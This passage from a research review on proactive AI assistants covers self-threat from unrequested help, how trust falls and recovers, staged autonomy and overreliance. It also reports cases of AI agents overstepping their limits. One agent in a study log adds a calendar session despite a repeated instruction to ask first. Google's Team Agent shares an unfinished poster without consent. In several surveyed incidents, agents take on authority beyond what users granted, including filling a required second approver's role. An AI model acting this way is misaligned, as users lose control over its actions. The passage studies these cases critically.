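Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, found a similar pattern for expertise. They asked 92 people to imagine taking longer than usual to code a new feature. In one version, the programmer asked an agent, CoCreator, to take over. In the other, CoCreator pointed out that the programmer was slow and offered to take over. Participants rated how much the agent made them doubt their skills, which the researchers call loss of competence-based self-esteem.

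This loss averaged 3.45 out of 7 for requested help and 4.21 for unrequested help. The difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for traits such as age and programming experience. It also depended on how much people said they knew about AI. The estimated effect of unrequested help is about 0.8 points for someone with average knowledge. It rises to about 1.5 points for someone one point higher on the seven-point knowledge scale and nearly disappears for someone one point lower.

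The people who rated their own knowledge of AI highest felt worse, even though they should be the least surprised by a capable agent. The questionnaire's measure of knowledge included whether people considered themselves one of the "experts" among their friends. People who take pride in their technical expertise may find it more hurtful when a machine points out that they are slow.

The scenario was also unusually harsh. In both versions, the agent would share its code with the team without the programmer checking it. The programmer chose not to review the code when asking for help, but when CoCreator made the offer, it told them they would "not be able to review" its work. Participants may therefore have objected to the terms as well as to the unrequested offer.

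### How much self-threat explains

Harari and Amir used mediation analysis to test whether self-threat could explain why people were less willing to accept unrequested help. They estimated how much unrequested help raised threat, and how much willingness fell with each additional point of threat among people who received the same kind of help. Multiplying the two estimates gives the indirect effect, the part of the fall in willingness that could be due to threat.

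In the second experiment, offering help raised threat by 0.46 points, and each additional point of threat was associated with a 0.47-point drop in willingness. The indirect effect is therefore about 0.46 × −0.47, or −0.22 points. Harari and Amir repeated the calculation on many random resamples of their data (bootstrapping) and found that the indirect effect was statistically reliable.

But this doesn't prove that threat caused people to reject the help. The researchers decided who read about unrequested help, so they have good evidence that it raised threat, but they didn't control how threatened each person felt. Someone who already dislikes AI might report more threat and less willingness for that reason alone. Annoyance or a loss of control could also produce both responses. Harari and Amir acknowledge that such feelings may operate alongside self-threat and don't try to rule them out.

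Some evidence suggests that annoyance can make help unwelcome. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), students who expected proactive help from an AI tutor to be annoying were less willing to accept it. Concerns about autonomy had no clear association with acceptance once the analysis accounted for how annoying, helpful and adaptive students expected the tutor to be. Those concerns may still matter if they are part of what makes help annoying.

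Even if self-threat does cause reluctance, it explains only part of it. In Harari and Amir's second experiment, willingness was about half a point lower for offered help than for requested help, and the indirect effect through self-threat accounts for a little under half of that difference. The unexplained share is larger in Diebel and colleagues' data. Unrequested help lowered people's intention to use CoCreator by 1.64 points, 1.41 of which remained after the researchers accounted for lost self-esteem.

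Researchers could test whether self-threat causes people to reject help by reducing the threat. They might ask some participants to write about a recent success before the assistant offers help. If self-threat is a cause, those participants should be more willing to accept.

### How colleagues see the user

Unrequested help can also affect a person's reputation, especially if the assistant speaks in front of others. In *The New Social Image*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) showed 50 people videos of a team meeting with an AI called TAI, a speaker inside a decorated pot that sat in front of the team leader. TAI gave good or poor advice, either when the leader asked or unprompted. Half of the participants, who had supervisory roles in real life, answered as the leader, and the rest answered as team members.

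Participants rated how far TAI seemed like the leader's superior, from 1 to 7:

| TAI's advice | Viewpoint | Waited to be asked | Spoke up unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Leader | 2.28 | 5.20 |
| Good | Team member | 2.52 | 4.48 |
| Poor | Leader | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| Poor | Team member | 1.76 | 1.52 |

Speaking up made TAI seem much more like a boss, but only when its advice was good. Participants also thought the leader's job was less meaningful in that case, and one said TAI "took [away] the whole glory". When TAI spoke up with poor advice, the leader could correct it and look competent. This fits Adam and colleagues' finding that only an agent more competent than the user causes self-threat.

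Good advice made participants feel more positive about the leader's situation when they imagined being the leader, but less positive when they imagined being on the team. One participant who imagined being on the team said the leader "doesn't seem to have many ideas or solutions himself". A manager could therefore be happy with an assistant that makes them look dependent, and this problem wouldn't show up in the manager's satisfaction ratings.

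However, the proactive TAI that gave good advice was also rude. It repeatedly finished the leader's sentences, and at one point he replied that he "was just about to say the same thing". The video can't show how people would react to an assistant that volunteered the same advice after the leader finished speaking, or sent it to him privately. Ghosh and colleagues also didn't measure whether the team would have made better decisions.

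### Imagined help and real help

Most of this evidence comes from people who read or watched a scenario and said how they would feel. They imagined the awkwardness of the offer but never received the finished slides or working code. The scenarios may therefore overstate how unwelcome the help would be, since a real consultant with a deadline might feel a brief sting and then be delighted with the draft. They could also understate it, because nobody's actual competence was in question.

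The outcomes were intentions, not behaviour. The University of Göttingen's *DFG-Projekt Harmful Help from Information Systems* raises the possibility that people who feel threatened will stop using a system altogether. That would be a serious problem, but one-off scenarios can't show whether it happens or whether the threat fades once people get used to an assistant.

Experiments with working assistants are more encouraging. Most students in Chen and colleagues' study preferred the standard proactive assistant, even though programming presumably mattered to their self-image. Its access to their code gave it an advantage, but if self-threat were a major obstacle, more of them should have preferred the assistant that waited.

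Useful help doesn't always make people think better of the helper. *When May I Help You?* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of people solved puzzles with a robot. On one puzzle, participants with prior experience of robots took less than half as long with a proactive robot as with a reactive one, yet they rated the proactive robot as less intelligent (2.95 compared with 3.70). Participants without such experience rated the proactive robot as more competent and felt less discomfort with it.

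This result resembles Diebel and colleagues' finding that people who knew more about AI reacted worse to unrequested help. But a low intelligence rating isn't the same as self-threat, and experienced users may have had higher standards. Only eight of the inexperienced participants used the proactive robot, so the difference between the two groups needs testing in a larger experiment.

### Whether asking first reduces the threat

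Harari and Amir found no significant difference in threat between offering help and acting without asking. This casts doubt on designers' common assumption that asking for permission makes a proactive assistant less intrusive. The groups were large, so this null result is more informative than many. The difference has a margin of error of about 0.27 points either way on the seven-point scale, so offering could be less threatening than acting by at most about 0.2 points, less than half of the gap between offered and requested help.

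Harari and Amir's results are compatible with the robot experiments in which people trusted milder initiative more. In the nesting box experiment, notifying did significantly better than acting, but suggesting did not, and Harari and Amir did not test plain notification. A notice such as "two of these figures don't match" may be less threatening than an offer to fix the slide, because it leaves the user to solve the problem.

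Another difference is that the robot studies measured whether people trusted the robot, while Harari and Amir measured how the help made people feel about themselves. A consultant could feel worse about their own work because they think an assistant is highly reliable. Control may matter more for trust, while self-threat may depend mainly on the implication that the person needed help. That implication is present whether or not the assistant waits for the person to accept before helping.

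"Acting" was also fairly mild in the presentation scenario, since PPointAI attached a draft that the user could ignore, whereas the nesting box robot carried out its choice. The offer wasn't very tentative either. It began with "let me help you with this" and asked the user to upload data before the tool had done any work. This extra effort may have offset any benefit from having a choice.

The decision rule can also count self-threat as a harm. In the original calendar example, the assistant should ask when the probability that the user wants the meeting moved is between 0.25 and 0.67. Suppose that any unrequested step, including a question, lowers the user's utility by 2 points because it makes them feel disorganised. Asking is then best only between 0.50 and 0.67. The assistant should stay silent more often because a question no longer avoids most of the harm.

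An experiment could settle much of this by comparing a notification, an offer, a draft and a completed action on the same task, and measuring trust and self-threat. Participants should actually do the task, so that they also find out whether the help was good.

### Possible remedies

Harari and Amir propose several ways to make unrequested help less threatening, but didn't test them. An assistant could start with small contributions and do more as the user gets used to it, as Gmail's Smart Compose did when it began by completing a few words and later completed whole sentences. It could say "Here are some ideas to build on your draft" instead of "I created a draft for you." It could also thank users for their earlier input, or praise their work before suggesting changes. Praise could easily backfire if the assistant gives it every time, because users would learn to expect a correction after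 it.

*Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* raises the possibility that unrequested suggestions strengthen a writer's sense of control. Writers may feel freer to reject a suggestion when they haven't put any effort into prompting for it. This is also only a hypothesis, but if true, it would be a reason to offer suggestions that people can dismiss without answering.

Among human colleagues, presenting help as part of an exchange of favours seems to reduce self-threat, according to Marr. It is unclear how this would work for software, since most users don't owe software favours.

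An assistant's appearance can also affect how people feel about its help. In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Will I Look Dumb?*, 187 people solved word puzzles that supposedly measured intelligence and automatically received hints on the harder ones. Participants felt more embarrassed when the hints came from a computer icon with a face than from a plain one, but only if they believed that intelligence is fixed. This is modest evidence for leaving out the face when an assistant corrects someone's work.

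Waiting for a request has the most direct support. It lowered self-threat in both of Harari and Amir's experiments, and Ghosh and colleagues' participants thought the leader's job was more meaningful when a competent TAI waited. But people often don't realise they need help, so waiting gives up the main advantage of offering it unprompted. The assistant could instead volunteer help with routine chores and hold back on work the user takes pride in, if users are willing to say which is which.

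## How trust falls and recovers over repeated use

Most experiments with proactive assistants measure trust during a single session. But people use a calendar assistant every day, and each scheduling conflict it catches or misses can change how much they trust it. Hoff and Bashir call this learned trust. The other two layers in their model are dispositional trust (a person's general tendency to trust machines) and situational trust (which varies with the circumstances). Both depend much less on the assistant's record, so a low rating on a hectic Friday may have more to do with the user's day than with the assistant's performance.

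### Why one error can outweigh several successes

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people to rate their trust in an algorithm after each of its recommendations. Participants studied 150 pictures, then looked at 40 pairs and picked the picture they had seen before from each pair. After each choice, the algorithm recommended one of the two pictures, and participants could change their answer. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

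| Algorithm's advice | Participant's first answer | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the participant's own answers were the same, wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. Lee and Moray found a similar asymmetry in 1992, when people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for three days. Trust rose slightly while a pump worked and dropped sharply each of the two times it failed.

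It can be rational for trust to fall more after an error than it rises after a success. Suppose a calendar assistant has made ten proposals, nine of them good, and the user estimates from that count that it is right 90% of the time. Another good proposal raises the estimate to 10 out of 11, or 91%, while a bad one lowers it to 9 out of 11, or 82%. The bad proposal changes the estimate nine times as much because the user already expected the assistant to be right.

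Counting doesn't explain everything in the table, though. When participants' first answers were right and the advice was wrong, they lost more trust if they ended up with the wrong answer (−5.0) than if they ignored the advice (−3.7), even though the algorithm had made the same mistake in both cases. Right advice also earned more trust when participants were wrong at first. A calendar assistant may therefore gain little trust by pointing out a clash the user already knew about, and lose less trust over a mistake the user catches in time.

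Yang and colleagues told participants after every pair whether their answer was right, but users of a proactive assistant often get no such feedback. They may never find out that the assistant was right to stay silent or that it quietly fixed a scheduling clash, but they will probably hear about a meeting it moved by mistake. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time, and its user notices every error but only a quarter of the successes. In 100 cases, the user sees 10 errors and about 22 successes, so the assistant appears to be right only 69% of the time. A short weekly list of what the assistant did could correct that impression, but it would give the user another message to read.

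Errors don't always reduce trust for long. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), a study of physically assistive robots, trust in a bathing robot fell when the robot first made errors, then returned almost to its starting level even though the errors continued. The study offers no firm explanation, but people may have decided that these particular errors were minor.

### Correct results without permission

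An assistant can also lose trust by doing the right thing without permission. Jio Oh and colleagues tested this in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* by asking 30 people, mostly students and all familiar with language models, to read four logs of an agent's work over a simulated week. Participants imagined being the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after Days 2, 4 and 7. The agent always did the work correctly but didn't always follow the user's instructions about when to ask first.

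In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. On Day 2, the agent proposes a session and waits for approval. The user repeats the instruction on Day 3. On Day 4, the agent adds a session in a free slot without asking, then reports what it did.

Across the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the agent broke the user's instruction after following it, and rose by 1.27 points when the agent went back to following it. When the agent followed the instruction, broke it and then followed it again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last step as highly appropriate (4.71). One participant explained that there was "no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior."

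The fall of 1.86 points combines the effects of two opposite failures. In some logs, the agent acted when the user had asked to approve each step, and in others it kept asking after the user had told it to go ahead. Oh and colleagues don't report separate figures for the two, so we can't tell from this number how much overstepping alone reduces trust. Needless questions clearly did some damage, since one participant stopped trusting an agent that had twice asked for approval it didn't need.

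Another part of the study suggests that people are much more willing to accept an unnecessary question than an unapproved action in exchange for more complete work. Participants chose between an agent that followed the user's instruction about approval but left something out and an agent that did complete work but ignored the instruction. They chose the obedient agent 68.3% of the time when the user had required approval, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had told the agent to act by itself.

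Participants also seem to have cared whether an agent followed the user's instruction, not just whether the instruction matched their own taste. When two agents did equally good work, participants picked the obedient one about as often when they would have given a different instruction (90.6%) as when they would have given the same one (85.7%).

### Help that arrives overnight

Oh and colleagues also asked about help that uses up something the user needs. In one scenario, an agent offers to write up the user's work history today, but this would leave too little of an AI service's daily allowance for a job application due that evening. Across three such scenarios, participants accepted the immediate help only 26.7% of the time, although it was correct. They were willing to use work done overnight 97.8% of the time, even though it needed correction the next morning.

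The contrast is less striking than it looks because the immediate help got in the way of an urgent task, while the question about overnight help was whether participants would use a flawed draft instead of starting from scratch. When a fairer comparison removed the conflict, leaving only a ten-minute review, participants preferred overnight help 64.4% of the time. One participant who preferred immediate help pointed out that people can't correct an agent midway while they are asleep.

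### What reading a log leaves out

Participants spent less than an hour reading about someone else's week of work. They didn't benefit from the review session or have to remove it from a calendar, so the study can't show whether a useful result would have softened their reaction. Robots in the box-collecting experiments gained trust by disobeying people, but their disobedience won participants more points. The user in the language-class case gained nothing from the agent's failure to ask.

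The violation was also unusually clear, because the user had repeated the instruction the day before. Real users often give vague instructions, and may blame themselves for a misunderstanding. Before each new rating, the survey reminded participants of their previous one, which may have encouraged them to change it. Oh and colleagues also could not observe what people do after losing trust, such as checking more of the agent's work, withdrawing permissions or giving up on it.

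### Google's Team Agent

A field study inside Google provides some of that missing evidence. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes Team Agent, which joined the chats, documents and bug trackers of more than 20 teams over five months. It answered questions, but also filed bugs, scheduled meetings and commented on conversations without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, who had used it for between one week and five months.

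One participant had put an unfinished poster in a team folder. When a colleague asked in the chat how the poster was going, the participant said they couldn't wait to show it, and Team Agent posted a link to it. The agent had access to the folder, and the link was correct, but the participant didn't want anyone to see the poster yet. A more accurate model could easily make the same mistake, because the folder may not show which files their owner considers private. The agent would have avoided the problem by asking the participant before sharing the poster.

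The wave of document comments had a different cause. Team Agent compared versions of documents and marked the differences as errors, when they only reflected changes in the team's plans. Developers arrived in the morning to a pile of notifications and had to stop work to go through them. The main problem was the agent's competence, and the number of comments made it worse. Asking permission before every comment would have replaced the comments with a pile of permission requests, so the agent needed a better understanding of which documents were current.

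Team Agent made the unwanted meeting offers because it treated lively discussions as conflicts. When two people were happily debating in the chat, it would suggest that they meet to settle their differences. One participant pointed out that one of the two colleagues then had to turn down a meeting neither had wanted. Refusing was awkward, even though the offer left the decision to them.

However, another participant appreciated the agent's suggestion to hold a meeting when a long exchange needed one. One person called the agent a "lifesaver" but also complained about the document comments. Another said it had found a bug in a way no human would have tried. A third liked how nicely it nudged two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to continue in a side thread.

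How the agent was introduced affected how people judged its failures, so its record alone can't explain their opinions of it. A participant whose team was experimenting with AI by choice compared it to a puppy that they didn't trust yet but that had potential. Another felt that the company had "thrust" it on the team, and disliked its tendency to speak up.

Some lost trust may be hard to win back because people stop paying attention. One participant learned early "not to trust it" and began ignoring it. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, people saw the algorithm's next recommendation whether or not they trusted it, so their trust could always recover, but a user who mutes an assistant won't see it improve.

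Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with both positive and negative attitudes, so the interviews can't show how common each reaction was. Because they didn't measure trust over time, their evidence is better for identifying causes of lost trust than for estimating how long the loss lasts.

### Trust over months of use

Experiments with proactive assistants rarely last long enough to show how trust falls and recovers over repeated use. The mental-health chatbot study ran for three days, the code-editor study for five working days and the writing study for a week. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that controlled trials can show what causes a change but typically last only weeks, while field studies can follow real use for longer but can't establish causes. Simulated users can be studied indefinitely, but their behaviour may drift from that of real people.

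Studies of other AI tools suggest that trust can grow despite known mistakes. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) cites a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time while recognising its imperfections. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports ethnographic research on conversational AI in which early users felt able to do so much more that later failures seemed to have little effect on how much they valued the tool. They weighed these gains against the possible consequences of an error, and didn't seem to withdraw trust each time the AI was wrong.

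This is harder to apply to proactive help, because the assistant chooses the task. People can avoid asking a chatbot for things it does badly, but an assistant that volunteers help may offer it with those things too.

The largest set of usage data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

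Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting it work and stepping in if something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who dislike the agent presumably leave before their 750th session, so the experienced group probably includes more people who trusted it from the start. Some users may also have taken a while to find the setting. Users had asked Claude Code to do the work, so the data show people giving an agent more freedom in how it carries out a task, which is different from welcoming tasks they didn't request.

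### Repairing trust

After a mistake, an assistant can apologise, explain, promise to do better or deny responsibility. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives sample messages for a robot that took a package to the wrong room. A short explanation is "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery." In the denial, the robot blames the room information instead.

Attempts to repair trust after an error have mixed results. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews experiments in which an apology helped when people blamed a robot's error on a lack of competence. But in an experiment by Esterwood and Robert, where the robot kept making mistakes, none of the four repair strategies restored trust to its earlier level. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as violations accumulate. A promise can make matters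 worse, because trust drops more sharply if the robot breaks it.

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the mistake to empathic or routine ones. However, each chatbot apologised only once, and people may like an apology without trusting the chatbot again.

These experiments mostly test systems that fail at an assigned task. No published experiment seems to test how to repair trust in a proactive assistant, and an overstep may need a different response. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* draws on research about human relationships to distinguish failures of competence from failures of integrity. Explaining the cause helps after a failure of competence, but a failure of integrity needs a different response.

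Team Agent's failures need different remedies. For the document comments, "I compared an old version with a new one" would be a useful explanation because it tells developers which comments to ignore. The language-class agent acted without asking, which more skill would not fix. Its user would need some assurance that it will ask next time, and a setting that blocks unapproved changes would provide more assurance than an apology. Researchers could test this by having an assistant overstep, then giving some users an apology, others an undo button and others a block on further changes.

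A persuasive apology makes the user's trust less accurate if the assistant is still as unreliable as before, so attempts to repair trust shouldn't always aim to raise it. Experiments on trust repair should therefore also check whether people catch the assistant's next mistake.

### Autonomy earned in stages

Several of Team Agent's users thought it had started with too much freedom. One compared it to a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more responsibility after doing them well. Another said they might accept more initiative from the agent "if it's earned agency." Qadri and colleagues therefore propose that teams start with tight limits on what an agent does unprompted and relax them as it shows it is competent.

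They don't specify the stages. For a calendar assistant, they might look like this:

| What the assistant may do | Evidence for allowing it | Reason to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Mention clashes | Correct answers when the user asks about the calendar | Frequent notices about clashes the user knew about |
| Propose a new time | Notices that were correct and useful | Proposals the user often has to correct |
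| Move internal meetings and report the change | A long run of good proposals for internal meetings | Unwanted moves, or any move outside the agreed limits |
| Move client meetings | A separate record with client meetings | One serious mistake |

The more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence is needed before an assistant acts without asking. In the earlier calendar calculation, which counted the damage to later acceptance, acting was better than asking once the user was at least 83% likely to want the move. An assistant whose proposals are right 83% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting 17 in a row right, so 17 straight successes would be reasonable evidence that it does better. If a mistake with a client is so harmful that the assistant must be right 99% of the time, the same test takes 299 straight successes, or more than a year at five proposals a week.

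An assistant that has long done well at some tasks may still do badly at new ones. One Team Agent user noted that the agent did some things very well and others really badly, a combination that seldom occurs in people. A junior employee who handles internal meetings sensibly probably also knows not to annoy a client, but an AI that handles the meetings well may still annoy the client. This is a reason to grant permission separately for each kind of action.

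Users already seem to adjust an agent's permissions as they use it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), some software practitioners became more willing to grant permissions as they gained experience with an agent, but were more cautious when it could change something. Some said they would never let an agent carry out certain operations by itself. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant access after an agent had made a mistake.

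A user's approvals are weak evidence that the assistant deserves more freedom, because people often approve without checking. In Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Results, such as whether the user later reversed a change, would be better evidence. For security, *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) recommends evidence about the agent that it can't produce itself, such as an independent audit. It also raises the problem of agents that change after authorisation. For example, if a developer replaces the model behind a calendar assistant after 17 good proposals, those proposals are evidence about the old model.

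Permissions should also expire when the reason for them ends. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 44 incidents in which an agent's access or authority extended beyond what the user had granted. In 28 of them, which involved more autonomous agents, authority from one task carried over into later activities. In one case, an agent took over an engineer's place in an approval process that required a second person, so the engineer still counted as that person despite no longer making the decision.

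If every error sends the assistant back a stage, one that is right 95% of the time will lose its permission after about 20 actions on average, and the user will have to answer the same questions again. It makes more sense to tolerate occasional bad choices within the agreed limits but respond immediately when the assistant ignores those limits. The user also has to know that a change in permission took effect. One Team Agent user would tell the agent to respond less and get a "Sure", but had no idea where it had stored the instruction.

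Some teams improvised a form of staged autonomy by confining Team Agent to low-stakes tasks or internal chats. Nobody compared those teams with others, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether staged autonomy works better than full autonomy from the start. A good test would randomly assign teams to one or the other, use the same agent for several months, and record both the agent's mistakes and the useful help each team missed out on. If it recorded only mistakes, staged autonomy could look better just because the agent did less.

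## Overreliance on help that was not requested

An assistant can keep its users' trust and still harm them if they stop catching its mistakes. Suppose the calendar assistant points out a clash and proposes Friday at ten, when a key colleague is away. A user who had already looked through the week might spot the problem, but one who learned of the clash five seconds ago may just accept. People may therefore overrely more on help they didn't request than on help they did. There are also reasons to expect the opposite, and few experiments directly compare requested and unrequested help.

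### Why people might accept it too easily

People who ask for help have usually thought about the problem first, if only enough to phrase a question. Unrequested help can arrive before a user has formed a view to compare it with. It may then act as an anchor, pulling the user's final judgment towards it.

There is direct evidence for this step, although it comes from shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people judge four products that a friend had supposedly asked them to buy. Everyone read the product description first, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some actual reviews, in either order. The summary swayed people more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary and often underestimated how much the summary had affected them.

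Forming a view before seeing an AI's advice only partly protects people from overrelying on it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathology experts who made their own estimate before receiving the AI's, and found that they gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own when they settled on a final answer. An expert who started at 20% and then received an AI estimate of 40% would end up close to 30%. The experts moved towards the advice whether this made their answer better or worse, and time pressure seemed to strengthen the effect.

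Accepting a suggestion is also easier than checking it. To check the Friday slot, the user has to open several calendars, but accepting it takes one click. If the assistant moves the meeting without asking, accepting the change takes no effort. Effort seems to be part of the reason for automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny. In its review of earlier work, *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that people overrely less when checking is more worthwhile.

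The most detailed evidence on how people fail to check an assistant's help concerns help they requested. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers and logged what 77 people did with them. Those who overrelied most tended to skip the task instructions and paste in whole sections. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question but still accepted the error. Nobody has shown that people check unrequested help less than requested help, although the developers in the code-editor study responded to it faster.

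Finally, users may learn to wait for help instead of trying by themselves. The evidence for this is the weakest, consisting of a few interview remarks from a study described below. A user who is used to being told about clashes may stop looking for them, and then miss one that the assistant overlooked. Measures of overreliance based on accepted suggestions can't detect this mistake, because there was no suggestion to accept.

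### Why they might be more suspicious

People who ask an assistant for advice usually think it is worth asking. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports an experiment in which people who requested a chatbot's advice on planning an event had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI than people who didn't. Someone who gets the same advice without asking may be harder to convince.

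Writers may also feel freer to reject a suggestion if they didn't have to make the effort of asking for it, and according to *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support*, they may be less anchored by it. The shopping experiment would suggest the opposite, but no one has tested whether writers respond this way. Both effects could occur if early advice anchors people who have no opinion yet and irritates those who do. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) cites evidence that people may resist unrequested advice when it contradicts their first idea.

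More suspicion isn't always better, because users may also distrust good advice. Research on medical software has found that doctors accept far fewer recommendations when the software makes many.

### Measuring overreliance

Researchers use three behavioural measures to find out whether people follow the right advice:

- Acceptance of wrong advice is the share of wrong suggestions that a user follows. This is the usual measure of overreliance.
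- Rejection of right advice is the share of right suggestions that a user turns down, and it measures underreliance.
- Switching from a correct first answer is how often a user who started out right adopts the assistant's wrong answer.

The strictest measure of harm is how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing advice, because someone who accepts a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake alone. But to observe a switch, researchers have to ask for an answer before they show the advice, which gives people time to form a view. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used a procedure with several steps, while only four showed the advice from the start (some did both). Much of the research on appropriate reliance may therefore understate how much people overrely on help that arrives before they have formed a view.

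Overall accuracy can hide overreliance. In a hypothetical example, an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right. Users who get the suggestions without asking accept 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Users who ask for them accept 85% and 40%. When users reject a suggestion, they find the correct answer themselves half the time. The two groups end up with almost the same number of correct answers, 81 and 80, although the first group accepts 14 wrong suggestions and the second accepts 8.

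| | Unrequested help | Requested help |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 14 | 8 |
| Suggestions rejected | 10 | 24 |
| Correct answers after rejecting | 5 | 12 |
| Total correct answers | 81 | 80 |

The groups do about equally well, but their errors have different causes. In the unrequested group, 14 of the 19 errors come from following the assistant, compared with 8 of 20 in the other group. This difference matters if the assistant becomes less accurate, for instance on an unfamiliar kind of task. If only 60% of its suggestions were right, the unrequested group would score 64.5 and the other group 67.5. The two groups would score the same if 75% were right.

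Whether the group given unrequested help relies on it too much depends on the definition of overreliance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several in use. Under one, people overrely if they accept more suggestions than the assistant gets right. The group given unrequested help accepts 90 when only 80 are right, so it overrelies, while the other group accepts 76 and does not. Under another, people overrely only if they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, and neither group does. A third definition compares cases in which people would have been right alone with cases in which they would have been wrong, so applying it requires knowing what they answered before they saw the suggestions.

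*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI designs using signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Applying the theory to the invented groups gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.12 for unrequested help and 1.29 for requested help, a fairly small difference. The decision criterion differs much more, at −1.08 and −0.39, where a lower number means a greater readiness to accept. The unrequested group is therefore only slightly worse at telling good suggestions from bad, but much readier to accept suggestions of either kind. Slowing these users down might make them more selective or might only make them reject more good advice, so a test of any remedy has to count how much good and bad advice they reject.

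### When accuracy hides the difference

A real experiment produced much the same pattern as the invented one. In *To Trust or to Think*, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its suggestion appeared immediately in two designs. In three others, people had to do one of three things to see it: press a button, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds.

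| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Button, own answer first or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same whether suggestions came immediately, after a delay, or on request. But when the AI was wrong, people who got its suggestion immediately were right only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that people with immediate suggestions did better when the AI was right (roughly 72% versus 67%).

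This is the closest the research comes to comparing requested with unrequested advice, both when the advice is right and when it is wrong. However, the 48% figure combines results from the button design and the other two designs. The three didn't differ significantly, but the experiment can't show precisely how much difference the request made. The AI also had a suggestion for every question, whereas a proactive assistant chooses when to speak.

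The experiment also shows why trust ratings can't replace behavioural measures. Average trust was 3.91 out of 5 when suggestions appeared immediately and 3.72 in the other three designs. This difference was not significant, so a questionnaire alone would probably have missed the 16-point gap in overreliance. Higher trust in this experiment was mostly a sign of overreliance, since people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions but not significantly more likely to follow its right ones.

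### Wrong answers, requested or not

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the largest comparison of requested and unrequested wrong advice. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that the AI model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

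In the third study, people could request the AI's answer, and in the fourth, it appeared automatically. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | Correct answers, nothing at stake | Correct answers, money at stake | Declined to answer, nothing at stake | Declined to answer, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3, no AI | 28% | 27% | 32% | 41% |
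| Study 3, AI on request | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 4, no AI | 27% | 27% | 35% | 39% |
| Study 4, AI shown automatically | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% |

People did slightly worse when the AI's answer appeared automatically than when they had to request it, but this may be only because they saw it more often. With no money at stake, people in the third study requested the answer for 5.27 of the six questions, or 88%. If they had done as well as the group without AI on the other 12%, and as badly as people with automatic answers on the rest, they would have got about 10% right, close to the actual 11%. The same calculation with money at stake gives 17%, and the actual figure was 16%. The results are therefore consistent with people being equally likely to follow an answer they see, whether or not they requested it.

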